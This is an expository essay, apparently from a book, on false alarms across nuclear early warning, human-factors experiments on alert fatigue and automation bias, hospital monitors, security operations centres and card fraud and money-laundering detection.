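It was a tense time. In June the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that the two countries were approaching a nuclear war through "miscalculation", according to notes published by the National Security Archive (2013). On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

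Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews years later. The satellites had reported five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to use far more. The satellite system was new, and he did not trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, but at first this was weak evidence, because missiles from the United States would not yet have come into their view. He said he had never been certain. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glow of rocket motors.

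Petrov had weaker evidence than the American officers had in June 1980. They could check a false display against working sensors that should already have detected any real missiles. Petrov had to judge whether the sensor itself was wrong, and his main argument rested on an assumption about American strategy. That assumption would have misled him if the United States had opened a war with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership.

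Petrov could not have launched anything himself, although popular accounts often say that he prevented a nuclear war. His job was to report what the satellites showed. If he had confirmed the attack, the warning would have gone to his superiors and the General Staff, and the country's leaders would have decided whether to retaliate. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could decide to use nuclear weapons on the basis of one source, and that evidence from radars, satellites and intelligence would all have to agree. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has also questioned the popular account.

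Petrov removed a false report from a process that had other checks, which is a more limited achievement than the legend suggests. How well those checks would have worked is hard to judge, because much less of the Soviet record is public than of the American one. If he had confirmed the attack, his superiors would have had only minutes to find the mistake, at a time when they already feared a surprise strike.

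The last well-known alarm of this kind came after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators it resembled a missile from a submarine, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated. The alarm ended when it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, and another office had the notice, but it had not reached the radar crews. The radar had correctly detected a real object, as in the March 1980 alarm over Soviet missiles, but the crews lacked the notice that would have explained what it was.

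### Skill or luck

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to unleashing nuclear war. They concluded that people had correctly evaluated the machines' false information and prevented any irreversible reaction. Brown went further and suggested telling the press that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

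GAO was more concerned. It wrote in 1981 that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, and a GAO witness testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". That phrase is vague and could describe the bomber crews starting their engines, which the senators considered a sensible precaution.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made the more serious objection in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). As Burr summarises it, the outcome depended on circumstances as well as judgment. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or the two countries had been in a crisis, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. Sagan also thought that defence officials had learned too little, because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape for failures caused by the design of the whole system.

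Hart and Goldwater's figures allow a rough estimate of how likely the first coincidence was. If the 147 possible threats had fallen at random over the 18 months, the chance of one starting during any particular half-hour was about 1 in 180. With two or three computer faults a year, the chance that at least one fault would coincide with such a detection reaches roughly 13% over ten years. Most coincidences would probably have been harmless, since officers dismissed nearly all of those detections quickly. But the officers would have lost the clearest sign that the displays were wrong, which was that the sensors had detected nothing.

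Sagan's point about crises has a counterpart in Bayes' rule. An officer needs little contrary evidence to dismiss an alarm in a calm year, when the prior odds of an attack are tiny, but should be slower to dismiss the same alarm in a crisis, when those odds are higher. The successes of 1979 and 1980 came when relations were poor but nobody expected war that day, so they are weak evidence of how the system would have performed during something like the Cuban crisis. Petrov's decision partly answers Sagan, because he dismissed an alarm in a much more frightening year, but it is a single case from a different system, and by his own account he was unsure.

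Arms-control writers have concentrated on what happens after a warning. In the late 1970s, American war plans gained an option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. A launched missile cannot be recalled if the alarm proves false, whereas a bomber crew can still shut down its engines. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, argued that the option weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. Odom raised the same worry in a 1979 memo, which the National Security Archive later published. He argued against launching missiles quickly on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough".

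Even reversible precautions carry some risk, because the other side can see them. After the June alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. A defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

On this evidence, the senators were right about the alarms they studied. In each case the officers reached the correct answer within minutes and for good reasons. But they had working sensors and direct lines to those sensors, and there was no crisis at the time. A record that includes no real attacks also cannot support Brown's claim of "no chance".

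The United States committed in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision. None of these promises requires a second kind of sensor or guarantees the decision-maker a minimum amount of time.

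## What frequent false alarms do to the people who check them, 1984–2026

After the alarms of June 1980, Harold Brown worried that repeated false warnings would lead people to ignore a real one. Psychologists began to measure that danger a few years later. They also found that people follow a machine's wrong advice, stop looking for anything it has not pointed out, and overlook rare things in plain view.

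"Alert fatigue" usually means slow, weak or absent responses to alarms after many false or unimportant ones. These responses have more than one cause, and the causes need to be treated separately because a change that makes reviewers less dismissive of alarms can also make them more likely to believe false ones.

### Losing trust in the alarm

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported the first thorough laboratory research on how false alarms affect people. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and later threatened them again. The second threat frightened them less, judging by physical signs such as heart rate.

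People can feel less fear and still act on a warning. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note on public warnings that draws on Breznitz's book, distinguishes a single false alarm from a series. If people understand why one false alarm happened, they usually respond just as well to the next warning. But when a high share of the warnings about a hazard are false alarms, people act on them less over time. Explaining each false alarm afterwards helps. NORAD's commander could take four months over one, but someone who clears a hundred alarms in a shift will seldom get an explanation for any of them.

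In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and repeatedly interrupted them with cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all of them or none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, his dissertation on the experiment, Bliss (1993) added that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but only modestly.

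Matching is a poor policy when people can't tell which alarms are more likely to be true. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and someone answers 25 at random, they will answer about six of the true alarms and ignore the other 19. Under the cost rule for acting on an alarm, they should answer all 100 if a 25% chance is high enough to justify an answer, and none if it isn't.

The lowest precision in this experiment was 25%, far above the 0.1% of the detector that screened ten million accounts. If people still matched their response rate to precision at that level, they would answer one alarm in a thousand. Bliss and colleagues did not test precision that low, and people might well behave differently when checking alarms is their only task.

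### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

An alarm system gives its user information even when it is quiet. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, therefore distinguished compliance, the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing while it is silent.

In Meyer's analysis, a rational user's compliance (acting on an alarm) depends only on precision, and their reliance (not checking when there is no alarm) depends only on how often silence is correct. The account detector's alarms are right about one time in 1,054 and its silence is wrong about one time in two million, so an ideal user would doubt every alarm but see no need to search the accounts it didn't flag. Frequent false alarms should make people less willing to act on an alarm, without making them check more when there isn't one.

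In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked 32 students to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge moved outside its safe range, which happened in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no help, and the others had an aid that spoke aloud when it detected that the gauge had left the safe range.

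One group had a perfect aid. Another group's aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms in the 40 normal trials. The last group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The two faulty aids were therefore both 60% accurate overall, and the students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| Aid | Alarms that were true | Silences that were correct | Response time when a true alarm sounded | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) |
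|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no alarms | no alarms | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

In the last column, d′ is a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, regardless of which answer they tend to give. A higher number is better.

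Misses affected students as Meyer's analysis predicts. Students whose aid missed some failures answered its alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid, because they knew an alarm meant a failure. They stopped trusting the aid when it was silent and watched the gauge themselves, so they overlooked only about 5% of the failures it missed.

False alarms hurt performance more. Students whose aid caught every failure but also gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid.

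Their joystick work also suffered while the aid was silent and they had no reason to look at the gauge. Their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 131 or less in both the unaided group and the group with the perfect aid. Earlier experiments with pilots flying simulated drones had suggested the same effect but had too little data to confirm it. Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms are obvious at once, whereas misses may go unnoticed, so people who keep seeing false alarms conclude that the whole system is unreliable.

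Each group had only eight students, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The failures were also common and the gauge was hard to check. But the result is worrying for any system that allows false alarms in order to catch everything, because its users may respond slowly to real alarms and make needless checks in between.

### Automation bias

The students with the alarm-prone aid distrusted it too much. Automation bias is the opposite error, in which people accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence they have. It can be a commission error, in which someone follows a wrong prompt, or an omission error, in which someone misses an event because the machine gave no prompt. In Meyer's terms, the first is too much compliance and the second is too much reliance.

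The standard experiment is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Half of its 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator with an automated aid, and the other half used only their instruments. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the experiment to the aviation industry as a warning about cockpit design.

Skitka's final report to NASA, in *Automation*, gives more detail on an experiment with the same design and numbers. Each student flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes, tracking a target while responding to gauges and to points on a map. There were 100 events that required a response. The aid announced most of them and recommended what to do, but it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The students with the aid knew that it could make mistakes and that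 the gauges and map could not.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on their screens. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for those without it. Removing the aid would have prevented these errors but caused more ordinary ones. An organisation whose rare failures are much worse than its common ones could still reasonably choose not to use it.

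The aid announced 94% of events, but when asked, the students guessed 81% on average. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments tended to make more of both kinds of error. So people can express doubts about a machine in a questionnaire and still obey it, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask staff how much they trust their alarms.

Skitka also tested some obvious remedies on 144 more students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor the screen and also did multiplication problems.

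The second person made no measurable difference to either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students that they must check every instruction. Teaching them about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. The experiment shows that a second person adds little when both people start from the machine's answer. It provides little evidence about a second reviewer who works separately, because the co-pilots were busy and saw the same prompts as the pilots.

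### Missing what is rare

The prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, occurs even without a machine or false alarms. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a task somewhat like screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% of the displays did. Someone who reviews alarms with very low precision is in a similar position, since nearly every case they open is harmless.

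Researchers then disagreed about whether the volunteers had failed to see the tools or had only answered too fast. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who each searched 1,400 displays (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
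|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Letting participants correct their answers removed most of the prevalence effect. They had often pressed the "absent" key out of habit and noticed the tool just afterward. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the effect should matter less in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image. They cited a laboratory study of radiologists that had found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

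Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. The additions raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing them. Months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, knowing they were in a study.

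The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, which the researchers accepted because no clinic could raise its cancer rate to 50% without its staff noticing. They argued that radiologists should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patients are real.

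The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% of healthy cases) than in the laboratory (27%), although that difference could be due to chance. This fits the idea that people demand more evidence before saying yes when what they are looking for is rare, which isn't always a mistake. Among 1,000 women, three of whom have cancer, the clinic readers would have found about 0.5 more cancers by using their laboratory standard, but they would also have recalled about 70 more healthy women, or roughly 130 for each extra cancer found. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the relative harm of a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall. Evans and colleagues' test cases may also have been harder than ordinary ones.

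The same reasoning applies to the ten million accounts, where the first reviewer missed 10% of the 95 dangerous accounts the detector flagged. At a 30% miss rate, the reviewer would dismiss about 28 of them, three times as many. A lower rate of false confirmations might partly make up for the extra misses.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) assembles 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It reports that earlier work consistently found that rarity changes the standard of evidence people apply but leaves their ability to tell rare cases from common ones largely intact. In experiments it describes, the direction of the change depends on feedback. When people learn after every case whether they were right, a long run of correct dismissals makes them stricter about saying yes. Without that feedback, people classifying one item at a time sometimes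 broaden their idea of what counts as the rare category and flag more items.

Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without giving any feedback, so feedback can't be the whole explanation. But the possibility of drift in either direction matters for reviewers who decide whether a message is threatening. If few threats arrive and nobody reports how past cases ended, a reviewer may start to count milder messages as threats.

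Mind wandering may also explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. The study relied on people's reports of their own thoughts, and 10% is not very rare. If the result holds at lower rates, boredom would be a larger part of the problem than misjudged odds.

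People also miss rare kinds of target more often than common ones. In data from a smartphone game about airport screening, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer may therefore do well on common kinds of fraud or attack and badly on an unusual one, and an average miss rate would not show the difference.

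The low-prevalence effect appears in many kinds of search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists driving hazards, luggage and skin lesions as examples. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained airport screeners are susceptible and that much of the research has found the effect hard to reduce. The best-known remedies are double reading and planted test cases, though *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted cases was no more sensitive than double reading.

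### Confirming everything or dismissing everything

The experiments on trust and on automation bias seem to contradict each other, but they differed mainly in how often the machine raised a false alarm. In Skitka's simulator, about 6% of the prompts were wrong, and students followed 65% of those even though they could see the machine was wrong. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, 44% of the alarms were false. Students accepted 35% of those, and they hesitated even when the machine was right. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but Bliss and colleagues found the same tendency within a single experiment, where people answered alarms more often when more of them were true.

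| Condition | Likely drift | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most prompts are right | Confirming without checking, and missing whatever the machine misses | Skitka |
| Many alarms are false | Ignoring alarms or answering them slowly | Bliss and colleagues; Dixon and colleagues |
| Real cases are rare among those reviewed | Dismissing real cases | Wolfe and colleagues; Evans and colleagues |
| Reviewers classify rare cases without learning the outcomes | Sometimes flagging milder cases than before | Caruso and colleagues |

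A raw detector for rare events produces mostly false alarms, so its reviewers will tend to dismiss too many alarms. Improving the detector eases this problem by raising the share of real cases in the queue, which weakens the prevalence effect, and by making alarms more believable. But a better detector also gives reviewers more reason to accept alarms without checking them and less reason to look at cases it didn't flag.

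A reviewer can make both errors in one shift, closing low-scoring alarms after a glance because they are nearly always false and confirming high-scoring ones just as quickly because they are nearly always true. The overall confirmation rate could look sensible even if the reviewer added nothing to the detector's score.

### Monitor alarms in hospitals

Some of the best field evidence comes from hospitals, because bedside monitors record every alarm and researchers can examine what was happening to the patient. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded all alarms for 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most only appeared on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

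Trained nurses then examined 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. Precision therefore overstates how often an alarm is useful to a nurse, because even a true alarm may need no response.

Drew and colleagues measured alarms but not fatigue. Bonafide and colleagues came closer to measuring fatigue in a 2015 study at a children's hospital, where they filmed nurses and timed their responses. They found that 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one.

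In a larger 2017 study, the same group filmed the care of 100 children and recorded 11,745 alarms, about 0.5% of which required action. Nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond, but they responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in a little over one minute and came sooner to children who had already had an alarm that needed treatment. The delays seem to have come more from nurses deciding which alarms could wait, based on the patient and the type of alarm, than from exhaustion. Bliss's students had much less opportunity to make such decisions. Tiredness probably played some part, since response times also grew as the shift went on.

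The evidence that false alarms lead to injuries is weaker than the evidence that they slow responses. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. Alarm fatigue was one of several contributing factors, along with alarms that staff had switched off or could not hear. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the count misses an unknown number of cases. It also can't show how many patients would have lived with fewer false alarms.

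Surveys find much more agreement than this. Korniewicz, Clark and David (2008) questioned 1,327 people, mostly hospital staff, and 78% agreed that nuisance alarms can reduce trust and lead caregivers to disable alarms. That is good evidence of what staff believe, but it doesn't show how often anyone disables an alarm or what happens to the patient afterwards.

Hospitals can reduce audible alarms. Whalen and colleagues (2014) described a cardiology unit at Boston Medical Center that changed its default alarm limits and silenced a class of alarms that reset themselves. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, and the unit reported no resulting harm to patients. But the study compared one unit with its own past, and serious events are rare enough that a few weeks without one is weak evidence that the change was safe.

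A randomised trial by Bonafide and colleagues (2018) found less benefit. The researchers assigned hospital units either to discuss the patients with the most alarms at a daily safety meeting or to carry on as before. The discussed patients had fewer alarms afterwards, but the overall alarm rate on the units did not fall significantly. Adjusting the settings for one patient at a time helps that patient but does not reduce alarms from the other patients, who account for most of the total.

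None of this evidence establishes whether fewer alarms lead nurses to catch more emergencies. The link between false alarms and slower responses comes from observational studies, and busy nurses may have both more alarms and less time to respond. Even without proof of fatigue, there is still a reason to remove an alarm that never calls for action, because answering it takes a nurse away from other patients.

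### Alerts in security operations centres

Large organisations now employ teams of analysts in security operations centres to do the job of Axelsson's one security officer. The analysts work through alerts from many detection tools. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 about these alerts.

Practitioners described a great many false alarms, but they attributed most of them to what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects the behaviour it was built to detect but the behaviour has a legitimate explanation. An administrator running a script at night can look exactly like an intruder. NORAD's radars had the same problem with falling rocket parts, and a more sensitive detector would not have helped in either case. The analyst needs to know what is normal in that organisation, and the tool often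 lacks that information.

The interviews explain the work well, but they can't establish a false-alarm rate. The 99% in the title reflects what practitioners perceive, and nobody checked it against a sample of alerts. Their accounts of becoming desensitised are also unverified. Commercial surveys also rely on self-reports, and their sponsors usually sell products meant to fix the problem. In Splunk's *State of Security 2025*, 59% of respondents said they had too many alerts, and Splunk makes software for managing them. Measurements like those from the children's hospital are much harder to find for security teams. They would relate an analyst's recent false alarms to the speed and accuracy of the next decision.

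The industry's current answer is AI systems that sort or investigate alerts before an analyst sees them. In *Beyond the Hype* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), 148 security professionals investigated two realistic alerts, some with an AI system's help. Those with help worked 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. The alliance ran the test with Dropzone AI, which makes the system. A test with two alerts also can't show how analysts behave after the system has been right several hundred times in a row, which is when Skitka's results suggest trouble would occur.

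Analysts at one centre used AI more cautiously when they could choose how to use it. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain commands and improve their writing, and decided for themselves whether something was an attack. This leaves less room for automation bias than having the system give a verdict first, but analysts must still judge every alert.

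Automated sorting changes the problem more when the system also closes alerts by itself. Suppose 1,000 alerts include ten real attacks, and an AI system closes 90% of the false alerts and, by mistake, one of the real ones. The analysts now receive 108 alerts, about a ninth as many, and nine of them are real. Precision rises from 1% to about 8%, which gives the analysts a much better reason to take each alert seriously.

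The remaining attack is among 892 closed alerts that no analyst has been asked to read. An analyst who opened 50 of them at random would have less than a 6% chance of finding it. At least 49 of the 50 would be harmless, and seeing so many harmless alerts would make the analyst more likely to miss a real attack.

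## Fraud detection, from payment cards to public benefits, 1990s–2026

A card issuer that doubts a purchase can ask the cardholder. Asking costs little and often settles the matter within minutes, so issuers can act on alarms even when most are false. A security analyst, by contrast, may have to search several systems to learn whether a script that ran at night was an attack. Banks that look for money laundering can't question customers as openly, and some benefit agencies have asked questions in ways that people could not answer.

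### From a score to a telephone call

Card issuers began using machine learning to find fraud in the 1990s. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network* (1994), Ghosh and Reilly trained a network on one issuer's past transactions and tested it on two later months of account activity. The network caught about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the existing rules, with one twentieth of the false alarms. Mellon Bank installed the network for its own cards.

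About 34 in every 100,000 French card transactions were fraudulent in 2023, according to the *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of France's Observatory for the Security of Payment Means (OSMP), a body chaired by a deputy governor of the central bank. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), puts the share at about 15 in 100,000 in 2024 for cards issued across the European Economic Area. The base rate also depends on how people pay. In France in 2024, fraud accounted for €11 of every €100,000 spent by card in shops, €155 online and €272 in mail and telephone orders.

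*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes five layers of control based on a system their industrial partner used every day.

1. The terminal checks the PIN, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit.
2. Blocking rules refuse payments that look plainly fraudulent. Investigators write these rules, which must raise very few false alarms because each one turns away a customer.
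3. Scoring rules, also written by investigators, compare an authorised payment with the cardholder's habits. A purchase on a different continent less than an hour after the last one would score high.
4. A trained model estimates the probability that the payment is fraudulent.
5. Investigators telephone the holders of the most suspicious cards, record whether each payment was genuine, and block any card that a thief has used.

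In this design only the first two layers can stop a payment. The model examines payments that have already gone through, so it mainly helps prevent further fraud on the same card. Other issuers score payments before authorising them, and OSMP describes systems that hold a payment while analysts check it. An issuer can also ask the customer to confirm the purchase in a banking app. Confirming takes an honest customer a few seconds, so an issuer minimising expected cost would ask at a far lower probability of fraud than it would need to refuse the payment.

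The customer's answer is usually independent evidence, because the features that led a model to flag the purchase, such as a foreign shop or a large amount, don't stop the cardholder from remembering it. But the answer is much less reliable when a criminal has deceived the cardholder. Commonly, a caller pretends to be a bank adviser and persuades the victim to approve the payment. Criminals took €516 million through such manipulation in France in 2025 (OSMP, 2026). That was just over 40% of all payment fraud, twice the share of four years earlier. Over the same period, the fraud rate on cards fell to a record low of €47 per €100,000, so criminals appear to be shifting from stealing card details to deceiving the people who confirm payments.

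Notifications help customers find fraud that the card issuer missed. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024), a survey of victims, found that learning of fraud through notifications was associated with faster discovery than reading bank statements. Twelve participants suggested alerts that would let them approve or decline each transaction.

### A hundred cards a day

Telephone calls take longer than messages, so investigators can make only a limited number. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues agreed with their industrial partner to assume that investigators could check 100 cards a day. One of their datasets contained 54 million online purchases over ten months, or about 180,000 a day. About 0.2% of purchases were fraudulent, or roughly 360 a day, some of them on the same card.

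The researchers therefore judged a model by the precision of its top 100 cards. Even a perfect model could not exceed 50% on a day with only 50 fraudulent cards, so they also divided the model's precision by the highest precision possible that day. A model that found 40 of the 50 would then score 80%.

Most earlier research used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen fraud higher than a randomly chosen genuine payment. Suppose that 0.1% of genuine payments score higher than every fraud, and that every fraud scores higher than all the other genuine payments. The AUC is then 99.9%, close to the maximum of 100%, yet investigators who check the day's 100 highest-scoring payments will find no fraud, because about 180 genuine payments rank above every fraud.

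Dal Pozzolo and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their data. A model trained only on investigators' recent findings had by far the worst AUC of the models they compared. But its top 100 alerts contained more fraud than those of a model trained on all payments from a slightly earlier period.

Precision depends on the base rate, so the researchers' models did best in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and badly in October 2014, the month with the fewest. OSMP warns against abandoning a model whose precision has fallen only because fraud has declined.

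The limit of 100 cards also affects what the model learns. At the end of each day, the issuer retrains it on the results of the investigators' calls, which cover only cards that the existing system flagged. The issuer learns about missed frauds later, from cardholders. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in a real system, the issuer had blocked 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, while most took up to a week or ten days. The issuer eventually records undisputed payments as genuine, so a fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed becomes an example of a genuine payment in the next round of training.

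Statisticians have a standard correction for samples selected in a biased way. They give each case a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection:

weight = P(selected) / P(selected, given this case)

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a correction that gives less weight to payments more likely to reach an investigator, and the model became less precise. Those payments are the ones that look most like fraud, so the model learned least from the best examples. The same correction worked when the researchers selected payments at random from those above €500, regardless of how suspicious they looked.

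Their own solution was to train one model on investigators' recent findings and another on older payments whose outcomes had had time to emerge, then average the two probabilities. The combination was more precise than a single model trained on all the data. It also lost less precision when the researchers created an abrupt change in the payments (7.7%, compared with 12.5% for a model trained only on the older payments). It still can't learn from frauds that nobody reports. Random checks could find some, but the researchers ruled them out because investigators would have to leave riskier cards unchecked. At a base rate of 0.2%, five random calls a day would uncover about four frauds a year, which supports their decision.

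Newer proposals would automate part of the investigation itself. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes a language model that gathers and documents the evidence in a card fraud case, partly in response to alert fatigue. An investigator who read only the model's summary would be open to automation bias, and would lack the cardholder's independent account of events unless someone still called the cardholder.

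### Genuine payments that banks decline

Central banks count payment fraud to the nearest euro, but official statistics on wrongly declined payments are scarce. The Federal Reserve's *NPIPS 2022 Survey* asked American card issuers for the number and value of all denied authorisations, a total that combines suspected fraud with ordinary refusals, such as those for exceeding a credit limit. Companies that sell fraud software publish estimates of wrongful declines, but high estimates help them sell their products. Issuers may not know how many payments they wrongly decline, because a customer whose card is refused can pay with another.

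An issuer might accept many wrongful declines because they cost it much less than missed fraud. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) assumes that an issuer refunds the full amount of a missed fraud, loses half of the sales it wrongly blocks, and earns a fee of 1.75% on each sale. Missing a €100 fraud then costs €100, while blocking a genuine €100 purchase costs half of the €1.75 fee, or about 88 cents. By the expected-cost rule, the issuer should decline any purchase with more than a 0.9% chance of being fraudulent. Of the purchases right at that threshold, about 99 in 100 would be genuine.

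The calculation counts only the issuer's money, not the shop's lost sale or the customer's embarrassment or hardship. It may also overstate the issuer's loss from fraud, since customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in the European figures for 2024. Even if the issuer lost only €62 on a €100 fraud, though, the threshold would be just 1.4%. Issuers that decline less often than this threshold implies presumably worry about losing customers for good.

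Wrongful declines also fall more often on people with unusual habits. *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection* (2020) reports an experiment on a system that banks use to check online purchases. The chance of a decline was below 5% for a small purchase from a familiar computer in the home region. It rose to about 50% when the experimenters overwrote the computer's identifying data or raised the price to $406. Shopping from Germany raised it to between 50% and 60%, and adding either of the other changes made a decline almost certain. Someone who buys an expensive ticket on a borrowed laptop while abroad would meet all three conditions. The experiment can't show how many honest customers do.

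People have little recourse when a bank blocks a single payment. A NatWest customer complained to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service that the bank's automatic system had blocked him from buying a couple of CDs. The ombudsman accepted that the bank could block a payment on reasonable suspicion, since the bank could not know what he was buying or whether the seller was honest.

### Suspicions that banks report to the state

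Banks also search their records for money laundering, which means disguising the origin of money from crime. An alarm goes to an analyst, who closes it or files a report with a government financial intelligence unit. The analyst can ask a customer where money came from, but a launderer will have prepared an answer. American, British and EU law forbids telling the customer about a report, so the bank can't discuss its suspicion with the customer, who could explain the payment.

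The analyst seldom learns whether the suspicion was right. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2019 that government agencies did not regularly give banks feedback on their reports. Unlike a card issuer, a bank therefore has little evidence for retraining a model or correcting an analyst. It can measure how many alarms led to reports, but that shows only how often its analysts thought an alarm was worth reporting, not whether they were right.

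The penalties also favor reporting. In Britain, bank staff who fail to report a suspicion can go to prison for up to five years. In October 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. American law protects banks from being sued over their reports, so a bank that reports an innocent customer faces almost no risk. If filing a report costs a bank $100 and failing to report a real case would cost it $1 million in expected penalties, filing makes sense whenever the probability of a crime exceeds one in 10,000.

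American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day, according to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. Britain's National Crime Agency received about 860,000 reports in 2022–23. Europol found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities in the EU investigated only about 10% of the reports they received.

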